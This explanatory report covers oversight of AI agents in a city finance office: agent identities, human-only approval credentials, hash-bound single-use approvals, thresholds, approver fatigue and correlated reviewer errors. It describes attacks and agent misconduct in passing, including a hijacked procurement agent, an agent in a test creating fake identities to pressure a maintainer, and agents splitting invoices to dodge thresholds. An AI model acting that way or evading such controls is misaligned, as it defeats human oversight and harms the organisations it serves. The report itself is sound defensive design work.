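Manji's remedy begins with giving each agent its own identity. The company had not yet tried this three days after the study ended, and its agents were still working through the lead's account. Such sharing is common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

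*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, so that a system can verify which agent is calling it. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance jointly, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. An organisation should keep a registry of approved agents and their roles, refuse any agent or key that is not in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This reconciliation should find any agent that someone started for a pilot and forgot.

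One agent can run as many copies at once, so its name alone does not identify a particular run. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, which would look like this in the city office:

| Kind of identity | What it identifies | City example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model | The one model behind all five agents |
| Agent | A model set up with particular instructions, tools and credentials | The invoice agent |
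| Workload | One running process | The instance that entered Harbour Paving's invoice |
| Delegated | Authority that comes from a person or organisation | The accounts supervisor's permission to enter this week's invoices |

The office should record the agent's identity, the person who delegated the work, the workload identity and the model's identity. The separation rule relies on the first two, which outlast any single instance of the agent. The workload identity lets an investigator trace a bad entry to a single run. It proves which process was connected, but not what that process would do next. The model's identity shows when two agents with different accounts are copies of one model and may share the same blind spots.

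Giving an agent its own identity makes it traceable but not safe. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust what it produces. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity, and nothing in them shows that someone else was controlling the agent. An office therefore also has to limit what each identity can do.

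### Approval credentials that only people hold

Most importantly, no agent should hold a credential that lets it give a required approval. Giving agents separate accounts does not prevent this on GitHub, because the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. A rule requiring one approval from another account would therefore accept an agent's approval. Manji notes that since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has also been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number.

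Manji therefore proposes changing which approvals the rule counts. The repository would list only people as code owners, and each change would need approval from one of them. Agents could still comment and press "approve", but their approval would not satisfy the rule. The city's payment software could do the same with a list of officers who may release a run.

The officer's credential also has to be one that the agents can't use in practice. If she approves payments in a browser on the computer where her agents run, an agent that can operate the browser may be able to approve them itself. Requiring approval on a separate phone or with a security key that needs a physical touch prevents this, as long as each approval covers one exact change.

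Published standards disagree about whether agents may approve actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by both the agents and a human for high-stakes ones. SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting software from tampering, is stricter. Its highest level requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected branch.

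SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that copies code between repositories, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent whose prompt one engineer can edit would probably fail that condition. An agent that reads suppliers' emails is also open to influence from anyone who can send it one.

SLSA's definition suits dual control better. Agreement between agents may still be a useful filter for the city's 9,600 routine writes a month, but the office should describe it to auditors as an automated check. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent change a supplier's bank account. They also say designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent could decide, it could classify its own request as routine.

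### Permissions out of the agents' control

An agent should have no rights over the rules that bind it, including the list of approvers, the number of approvals required, the thresholds that make a write sensitive, and its own permissions. The agencies tell developers to stop agents from changing their own privileges. They also want any unapproved delegation to another agent to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

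At Bashi AI, this would have meant removing administrator rights from the account the agents used. The agents could still have opened and merged pull requests, while a person with a separate login changed the settings. That person could still suspend the rule, so every change to it needs a logged time and reason. Auditors can also use SLSA's convention that any change accepted while a control is off resets the period for which the organisation can claim that control. By that standard, the ten-second suspension on 29 September reset the period.

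Permissions should also be short-lived. The agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. A thief can't use a copied credential after it expires. The city's payment agent prepares 60 runs a month, so if each permission lasts ten minutes, the agent has access for ten of the month's roughly 730 hours, or 1.4% of the time. Expiry doesn't protect against a malicious email that the agent reads during those ten minutes, so each permission also has to be narrow. For example, it could let the agent draft one run but not edit supplier records.

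When one agent hands work to another, the permission should only get narrower. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes tokens that enforce this cryptographically. An orchestrator that may enter invoices for the roads department can pass on permission to enter one of them, but the recipient cannot turn that into permission for the whole department. The cryptography does not ensure that the original permission was sensible. In some of the designs, a model chooses that permission by comparing the task's description with the available permissions, and it can choose one that is too broad.

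Expiry matters partly because agents can be hard to stop. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can carry on after the agent that started it has changed its plan. One design for withdrawing permissions leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as any other valid authorisation remains. If purchasing and accounts both authorise the supplier agent and purchasing withdraws, the agent keeps working. That may be right, but the purchasing officer should know that the agent still has access. Systems should also check permissions at every request, because an agent that relies on the saved result of a start-up check may keep its access after someone withdraws it.

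Another safeguard is to keep the ledger's password from the agent. In what Zhou and Zhang call credential separation, the agent sends its request to an intermediary, which holds the password, checks the request against the agent's permission and carries it out. A malicious email cannot trick the agent into revealing the password, because the agent never has it. However, the intermediary becomes an attractive target, and it should not be part of the harness. If it were, one fault could both expose the password and falsify the log of its use.

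### A record of who decided

Most systems of record have only one user field, so they cannot separately record the person with authority and the software that acted. *RFC 8693*, an IETF standard for exchanging access tokens, distinguishes two arrangements that look the same in a single field, impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives a person's rights and the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from that person. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity while acting for the person. Bashi AI's agents were impersonating Manji in this sense, with Manji's consent.

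Delegation is the right choice for an institution's records, but support for it is incomplete. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide some of the parts but no consistent way for different kinds of token to represent an agent acting for someone. Even a correct token is no use if the ledger saves only one name from it. An office should test this by making a delegated entry and checking what the ledger stored.

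Delegation alone still leaves out the decision. A token can show that the payment agent acted for the finance officer without showing that she approved this particular run. A full record of a payment release would hold at least these items:

| Item | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Payment agent | The payment software |
| Which instance | The process that prepared the run on Tuesday morning | The service that issues credentials |
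| On whose instructions | Accounts supervisor | The permission behind the credential |
| Who decided | Finance officer | The approval service, after she confirms on her own device |
| What she decided on | This run of 24 payments, as shown to her | The approval service |

None of these entries comes from the agent. As Manji argues, a record of a decision is credible only if it arrives through a channel the agent cannot use.

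The office also has to decide what an approval means. For the engineer who used review agents, approval meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not having read every line. The same engineer approved two other pull requests on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Reviewers should withhold approval until their conditions are met.

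Infosecurity Magazine suggests a quick check for gaps, which involves picking one consequential action an agent took last week and seeing whether existing records show which agent took it, what the agent was allowed to do, why the system permitted the action and what information influenced it. The record is incomplete if answering any of these questions requires asking the person who ran the agent.

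### Checking that two approvers are two people

Reserving approval for human accounts creates a reason to fake them. In a July 2026 test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. SLSA lists a simpler version among its threats, in which someone proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. It therefore bars any actor from controlling or influencing more than one account with review rights.

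To check that separate accounts are controlled by separate parties, the office should trace each account to whoever controls it. For every account that can approve, it should find out who holds the phone or security key, who can reset the login, and who instructs any agent that can use the account. It should then rerun the separation rule with the controllers' names in place of the account names. If the accounts supervisor instructs the invoice agent and also has an approver's login, the agent's account and the approver's account count as one party for any invoice the agent enters.

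Each approver should have one account, created from the staff list, and should receive their security key from somebody who knows them. An IT administrator who can create an approver account or reset an approver's login alone could use it to give the second approval themselves. The office should therefore treat both actions as sensitive writes that require a second person's approval and a notice to the account's owner. It should also close an approver's account on the day the person leaves, since someone else could use the idle login as a second identity.

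A check that different people controlled the two accounts would not have caught the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, because an engineer controlled the account that opened each pull request and Manji controlled the account that approved it. A credential that only Manji could use would have shown that Manji approved each change in person, but not how carefully Manji had read it.

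## Requiring a second approval for each sensitive change

A credential that only the purchasing officer can use shows that the officer approved something. The office must also show which change the officer approved and that exactly this change reached the supplier file. This requires a process in which the agent can propose changes but not make them.

Suppose Harbour Paving really is moving to another bank, and emails the city its new account number.

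1. The supplier agent fills in a proposal with fixed fields: the type of change, the supplier, the old account, the new account and the email that prompted it. Submitting the proposal changes nothing in the supplier file.
2. Fixed software checks the proposal against the office's rules. May this agent propose a change of bank account? Does the old account match the file? Does another supplier already use the new one? The software can allow a proposal, refuse it or send it to a person, and it sends every change of bank account to a person.
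3. The purchasing officer sees the old and new account numbers side by side, with the original email and the phone number that was on file before it came. The officer phones Harbour, which confirms the change, and then approves it on a separate device.
4. The approval service issues an approval grant. It contains a hash of the exact change, a unique number and an expiry time.
5. The executor, a small program that alone holds the password for writing to the supplier file, computes the hash again from the update it is about to make. If the two hashes differ, it stops.
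6. The executor makes the change and marks the grant as used in a single database transaction, so that either both happen or neither does.
7. If the officer has not answered by the end of the next working day, the proposal lapses and the file stays as it was.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, define the hash for a proposed write as

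h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here *t* is the tool (in this case, "change bank account"), *x* is the details, and *I* is a summary of the effects, which the server computes itself. *C* puts all of this in a standard form, because programs that order the same fields differently would otherwise get different hashes. *H* is the hash function.

### What the steps prevent

The hash prevents changes to the request after approval. Without it, an agent could get approval for one account number and submit another, either because an attacker had taken over the agent or because the agent rebuilt the request and got a digit wrong.

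The hash has to cover whatever will run. The first version of Jing's system checked only the description of an action, so after approval somebody could swap the file that carried it out. In a live test, two of seven altered files still did damage. After Jing made the system check the file itself, none of the seven ran. On the benchmark's 31 cases of tampering with approvals, adding a check of the file just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

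*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a design for signed single-use approvals, follows the same principle. The program at the last step rebuilds the action from the outgoing request rather than accepting a fingerprint from the caller. The rebuilt action must match the approved one exactly, so an approval to refund $40 does not cover a refund of $30, even if the office's policy would allow either.

The approval service must hash the same details that the officer sees. If the harness draws the approval screen, a fault in it could show Harbour's real account number while the service hashes a different one. The approval service should therefore build the screen from the stored proposal and read the old account number directly from the supplier file.

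Marking the grant as used prevents reuse. If Harbour changes banks in March and again in June, nobody should be able to submit the March grant in July and send payments back to the earlier account. Jing's system blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts when some used approvals still worked, and all of them once each approval worked only once. Wang warns that two separate databases of used grants can each accept a copy of the same grant, so the office needs a single list.

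If that list and the supplier file are in different databases, a crash can leave the grant marked as used but the file unchanged. The executor should then check the file before anyone retries the change. OpenPort has a related safeguard for retries. Every intended change carries a key, and a second request with the same key returns the first result without repeating the write.

The agent cannot approve its own proposal, because only the approval service can grant approval and it accepts only officers' credentials. The service also rejects approval from whoever instructed the agent.

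A valid grant can still be out of date. Say the officer approves a move from account A to account B on Monday, but the executor is down. On Tuesday Harbour sends a correction, and somebody enters account C by hand. On Wednesday the executor comes back and applies Monday's grant. The hash matches because nobody altered the proposal, and the payments go to account B instead of account C. To prevent this, the executor should check that the file still shows account A before it writes the change. OpenPort includes this check as an option.

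If an unanswered request counts as refused, an agent cannot get a change through by proposing it the evening before a holiday or by sending more proposals than the officer can read. When a request in Jing's system expires, the system records a refusal but attributes it to nobody, so the log does not show a decision that no one made. Refusal leaves the existing entry in place, which is usually safer. It is the wrong outcome when the existing entry is causing harm, for example when the proposal would restore a benefit that somebody stopped by mistake. Such proposals should go to a deputy before they expire.

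None of these steps ensures that the approval is correct. If the email were fraudulent and the officer skipped the phone call, the executor would accurately copy the fraudster's account number into the file.

### Two draft-and-approve designs

OpenPort is a specification for a gateway between agents and an application such as a ledger. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski et al., 2026) applies a similar process to the documents that agents read, such as a city's purchasing policy.

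| | OpenPort | ContextNest |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Changes that agents ask an application to make | Documents that agents rely on |
| A draft before approval | Has no effect on the records | Stays out of agents' search results |
| Default setting | Hold every write as a draft | Publish at once, unless the organisation switches on "governed" mode |
| Who cannot approve | Anyone who holds only the agent's credentials (for high-risk writes) | The author of that version, however senior |
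| What the published tests cover | Drafts and approvals, but not retries or out-of-date approvals | Finding the right documents, but not the approval rule |

OpenPort separates the credentials but leaves any further division of duties to the organisation, so a supervisor with an administrator's login could approve a draft from an agent they instruct. ContextNest's stricter rule about people would stop a supervisor from approving a document they wrote, but not one that the system lists as their agent's work. The city office would do best to combine OpenPort's safer default with ContextNest's rule, and to apply that rule to whoever controls each account.

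An organisation needs to control changes to the policy documents its agent searches as well as changes to its records. Sulpovar and colleagues describe a procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated risk threshold because the old policy is still in the search index. Requiring approval for changes to the supplier file would not catch this error if the approver relied on the same document.

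Both designs have a setting that switches approval off. OpenPort lets an operator allow chosen tools to run without review for a limited period. In ContextNest, one line of a configuration file controls whether the approval rule applies. Changing either setting should count as a sensitive write.

### What Jing's experiment measured

Building all this is more work than telling the model to ask first. Jing tested that simpler option on three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each was told to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions). Depending on the model, the five answers to a case agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases.

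The 78.1% figure overstates how often the models ignored the instruction, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission. Jing reasoned that an agent working alone would end up granting its own request, but in an office where the request reaches a person, asking is the right thing to do.

The main experiment used 313 cases to compare eight variants of the system, from direct execution to the full design. Five of the variants faced the same 117 harmful attempts:

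| Variant | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Fixed rules applied to the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full approval system | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with a last check of the file's hash | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The hash check made no difference to these attempts because they altered nothing after approval. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that had got past the approval system. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a program can access, whatever the approval software has decided. For the city office, the equivalent is database permissions. If the supplier agent's login cannot write to the supplier file, it matters much less whether the agent finds a request that the policy software misreads.

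The sandbox also caused all six wrongful refusals. The policy software had allowed those tasks, but its list of permitted locations was wider than the sandbox's. An office could probably avoid many of these refusals by making the executor's permissions match its policy.

The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks. Most of the figures record what the software would have permitted, and Jing used a model of the sandbox to get them. In a rerun of sandbox-relevant attempts in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 attempts with usable results (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close partly by coincidence, because the model had not predicted an effect for any of those five. The system also had four faults that appeared only when it ran, including a log that lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once.

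The main experiment had no human approver either. It treated requests for approval as granted, so it tested the system around the approver but not how much a person would add. Jing also excluded collusion between agents, so the results do not show what happens when one agent approves another's proposals.

### How many approvals people can handle

The approval screen gathers the evidence in advance, so an approval might take three minutes instead of the six allowed earlier for a full check. At that rate, approving all 10,000 of the city office's monthly writes would still take 500 hours, but approving only the 400 sensitive ones would take 20.

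Twenty hours is still optimistic. Each of the 90 supplier changes needs a ten-minute phone call, which adds 15 hours. Checking the 24 payments in a run takes 12 minutes at half a minute each, so the 60 runs add another nine hours. The total is 44 hours, a little over a week's work for one person. The software adds negligible time. Even in the slowest arrangement Wang measured, 95% of the final checks took no more than a third of a second.

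Approvers' attention is harder to plan for than their time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved the coding agent's commands while using it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

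The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it, may be part of the reason. The city's 400 sensitive writes come to about 19 each working day, so its officers would stay well below 50 in a sitting, but they could still be inattentive.

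Purchasing officers may do better than the testers because they know the suppliers and answer for the payments, while the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a person will notice a bad change when shown one.

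Frequent approval requests also lead people to set up standing exceptions. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. An approval screen for institutional records should therefore have no "don't ask again" button.

It helps to require an answer that the officer can only get by doing the check. When a supplier's bank account changes, the officer could type in the last four digits of the new number as the supplier reads them out over the phone, without having seen the number first. This takes no longer than pressing a button after the same call, and it is much harder to do without paying attention.

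The approving officer probably shouldn't see the agent's own argument for the change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those could persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewer did worse when it also saw the explanations and tool outputs. That result is for a model, but a confident explanation could easily sway a busy officer too, and the original email is better evidence.

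### Thresholds, batches and split changes

A threshold keeps the number of approvals down, but it also gives people and agents a reason to stay just below it. If the office requires approval only for invoices above $5,000, four invoices of $4,600 add up to the same $18,400 as Harbour's single bill, but none needs approval. A dishonest supplier might split a bill to avoid approval, and an agent might do it simply because the system rejected the large invoice and accepted a smaller one.

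The remedy is to apply the limit to totals as well as single amounts, such as the total for one supplier over 30 days. These totals should cover all the agents together, because a separate count for each agent instance would restart from zero whenever the office started a new instance.

Simultaneous requests can also push the total over the limit. Say the limit is $10,000, the running total is $8,000, and two instances each submit an invoice for $1,500 at the same moment. If both read the total before either updates it, each calculates a new total of $9,500 and goes ahead, and the total ends up at $11,000. Wang avoids this by checking and updating the quota in the same database transaction that uses up the grant. The second invoice would then raise the total from $9,500 to $11,000, so it would go to a person.

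Splitting can also involve two kinds of change. A fraudster who knows that the purchasing officer phones suppliers could first ask the city to update Harbour's phone number, which looks routine, and send the new bank account two weeks later. The officer would then call the number on file and reach the fraudster. The office should treat contact details as sensitive, or have the officer use a number that has been on file for several months.

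Repeated refusals are a warning sign. Claude Code's automatic mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An office could likewise pause an agent that keeps resubmitting refused proposals in smaller amounts.

Batching approvals reduces interruptions, and some evidence suggests that people review larger units more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. The comparison is weak, since people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. An officer can also approve a list of 24 payments as carelessly as a single payment.

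A batch is safest when its items are of the same kind and the unusual ones are listed first. One hash should cover the whole list, so that nobody can add a payment after the approval. If the officer removes an item, the approval service should produce a new list and hash. Bank account changes should not be batched, because each one needs its own phone call.

### When to require two people

One human approver is enough for most sensitive changes, because the agent that proposes the change and the officer who checks it are already separate. A second human approver is worth the time when a mistake would be very damaging and impossible to reverse, provided that person checks the change independently. In the city office, this could apply to payment runs that include a recently changed account, and to any change that loosens the approval rules.

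The benefit of a second approver depends on how careful both approvers are. If each misses 10% of bad changes and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If each catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch about 25%. Either pair will catch fewer if each approver assumes the other has checked properly. An office with inattentive approvers should reduce the number of requests before adding approvers.

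The approval service can help keep the two checks separate by hiding the first officer's answer from the second. The executor can require two grants that have the same hash and come from different people.

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, include a two-person rule for one kind of AI system. Under paragraph 5, an organisation may not act on an identification made by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

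The two-person requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by comparing faces in a video with a database, and does not cover changes to a supplier's bank details. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page explains that remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, for example to unlock a device. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

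According to the Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the person operating the system may be one of the two. The rule recommended here for the city office is stricter on this point, because whoever instructed the agent would not count as an approver.

The requirement does not take effect until 2 December 2027, a date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Systems already on the market or in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

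## Choosing a reviewer that catches different errors

A second approval catches fewer errors when the maker and checker tend to make the same mistakes, even if both are honest. Suppose the city office's agents make 10,000 writes a month and get 1% wrong, which is 100 errors. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the maker's and it misses 10% of those errors, 10 get through. If shared mistakes raise the miss rate to 60%, 60 get through.

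For example, Harbour Paving overcharges the city and sends a credit note for $1,200 that looks much like its invoices. The invoice agent enters it as a bill, so the ledger shows the city owing Harbour $1,200 more when it should show $1,200 less. The checker then reads the same misleading credit note, and if it is a second copy of the same model, it may well make the same mistake.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

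Two large comparisons in 2025 supported this concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

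Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An office that buys its checker from a second supplier could therefore get one that is nearly a copy of the maker.

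In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama scored 51%.

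Goel and colleagues also warn against judging similarity by raw agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Approval statistics have the same problem. When only 1% of entries are wrong, a checker that approves everything makes the right decision 99% of the time. The share of wrong entries it stops is a more useful figure.

Both studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A second model may therefore catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors, but the ledger may still end up with fewer errors because the newer model makes fewer.

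### What extra opinions are worth

An office might hope to solve the problem by asking many instances and combining their answers. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent opinions in such a group:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*N* is the number of opinions, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two opinions on the same case, measured across many cases. It is 0 if one opinion's error gives no information about the other's, and 1 if their errors always have the same direction and size.

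The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of *N* of them has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Dividing σ² by this variance gives N_eff. As *N* grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.5, a thousand opinions are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) estimated ρ from 2.51 million answers that 15 models gave to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Each error had a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from answer to answer. For a single model, ρ is A/(A + B), where A is the variance of the common part and B is the variance of the varying part.

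| Source of the answers | ρ | Worth of 2 answers | Worth of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.906 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.26 | 1.65 |

Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Making the models' output more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture significantly beat a team using only the most accurate model.

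Debate did not help much either. After two rounds in which agents saw each other's answers and could revise their own, the spread of answers had fallen by 93%, but the error they had in common had barely changed. If two agents disagree about the credit note and then settle on "bill" after discussion, their agreement is weak evidence that the document is a bill.

These were small open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, run with their reasoning modes off. A reviewer of records also has a different task, because it can read the document when deciding whether an entry is right. The figures illustrate how quickly extra opinions lose value, but they do not measure ρ for the city's invoices.

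### A fresh instance or a different model

A fresh instance of the same model has not seen the maker's reasoning, so it may catch swapped digits or a skipped line. It is much less useful for catching errors that come from the model itself.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six small models check answers to questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, and a fresh instance of the same model then judged the answer. On average, the fresh instances accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. The models also judged one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

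In the same study, when the model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. An office that has two instances of the model enter each invoice separately and compares the results could likewise miss many shared errors.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in text. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and measured the gain from checking as

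gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If an agent is right 70% of the time, and 80% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is ten percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

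This may be because some models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. Another instance of the same model may only repeat a check the maker has already done.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to office review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, split equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song compared ten ways of reviewing them in 900 sessions, using Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google. One review by a fresh instance of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by fresh instances of Claude found 64 (42.7%).

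Claude and GPT-5.4 did not catch errors independently. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If they had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 between them, instead of 85. Both missed another 65 errors.

The experiment does not separate the benefit of using a different reviewer from that of using a better one. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored slightly lower than a fresh instance of Claude. The fresh instance of Claude also found anywhere from 29 to 56 errors in different runs, and nobody kept the raw output of those sessions.

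The checker should probably be a different model from the maker and at least as capable. The type of work may matter too. Fresh instances of Claude did best on code, while the other companies' models did better on the tutorials, which are probably closer to a city's letters and case notes. Song did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

A different model also raises its own false alarms. In Song's data, about 9% of the other models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. A city's checker might reject a correct invoice because a tax rate changed after the model was trained. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the office's 9,900 correct writes, staff would have 495 false alarms to clear, which would take about 50 hours a month at six minutes each.

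### Testing an entry instead of rereading it

A reviewer catches more errors when told what to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 research papers and had two models review the papers. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and references.

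The two models missed partly different errors. With text alone and no special instruction, one found 36% of the numbers that contradicted a figure elsewhere in the paper, while the other found 1%. But neither caught any of the sentences that reversed a trend, such as saying that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising, so combining the two reviewers would not have helped with that kind of error.

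Jin and colleagues tried a narrower kind of test on answers that the checker had already accepted:

1. Find an alternative answer, and identify one visible detail that would separate it from the accepted one.
2. Ask a fresh instance to record that detail from the image without showing it either answer.
3. Keep or withdraw the acceptance according to what the instance recorded.

This test caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. That trade can be worthwhile when many answers are wrong, but not for a ledger in which 99% of entries are right. If the same rates held for all the city's writes, and the first checker had accepted 71 of the 100 wrong ones, the test would stop 17 of those and hold up as many as 1,200 good entries. It makes more sense for the few writes that somebody already has reason to doubt.

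For Harbour's credit note, a checker could copy out the document's title without seeing the agent's entry. Software could then compare the title with the type of entry. This is the same idea as having the purchasing officer type in the digits that a supplier reads out over the phone.

Even this test can fail if the scan cut off the words "credit note", because every reader may then make the same mistake. Harbour's monthly statement does not depend on anyone's reading of that page. It would show a balance $2,400 lower than the city's ledger, and a simple program could find the difference without understanding what a credit note is. Outside data are useful because they test a consequence of the entry, in this case the balance, and because Harbour's bookkeeper is unlikely to have made the city's mistake. They are less useful when both records come from the same wrong document.

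Fixed rules also fail differently from models, because they do not interpret a page. But they miss any error nobody thought to write a rule for. A rule that every bill must quote a purchase order would let the credit note through, since it quotes the order for the original job. A rule capping the total billed on an order at the amount ordered would stop it if Harbour had already billed the full amount.

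Hospitals make this choice when they check medication. In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices rates barcode scanning as more reliable than a second person for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but prefers a person for catching errors in programming an infusion pump. Scanning helps only with errors that a barcode can reveal. In *Simulated medication administration for vulnerable populations using scanning technology*, a pilot study with 30 groups of nursing students, scanning made no detectable difference to the number of errors, and the most common error was poor technique in giving the drug.

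### Whether a second person helps

Hospitals also provide much of the evidence on human double checks, because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. In a 1998 pharmacy study that ISMP cites, an independent second check caught 95% of dispensing errors, reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.25%, but results elsewhere vary widely.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested emergency and critical care nurses in a simulated sepsis case. According to ISMP's summary, double checks caught the wrong vial every time, compared with 54% of the time for single checks, but they caught only 33% of dosing errors, compared with 9% for single checks.

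Double-checking can have a small effect in routine work. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who ran it doubted that the difference mattered clinically. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

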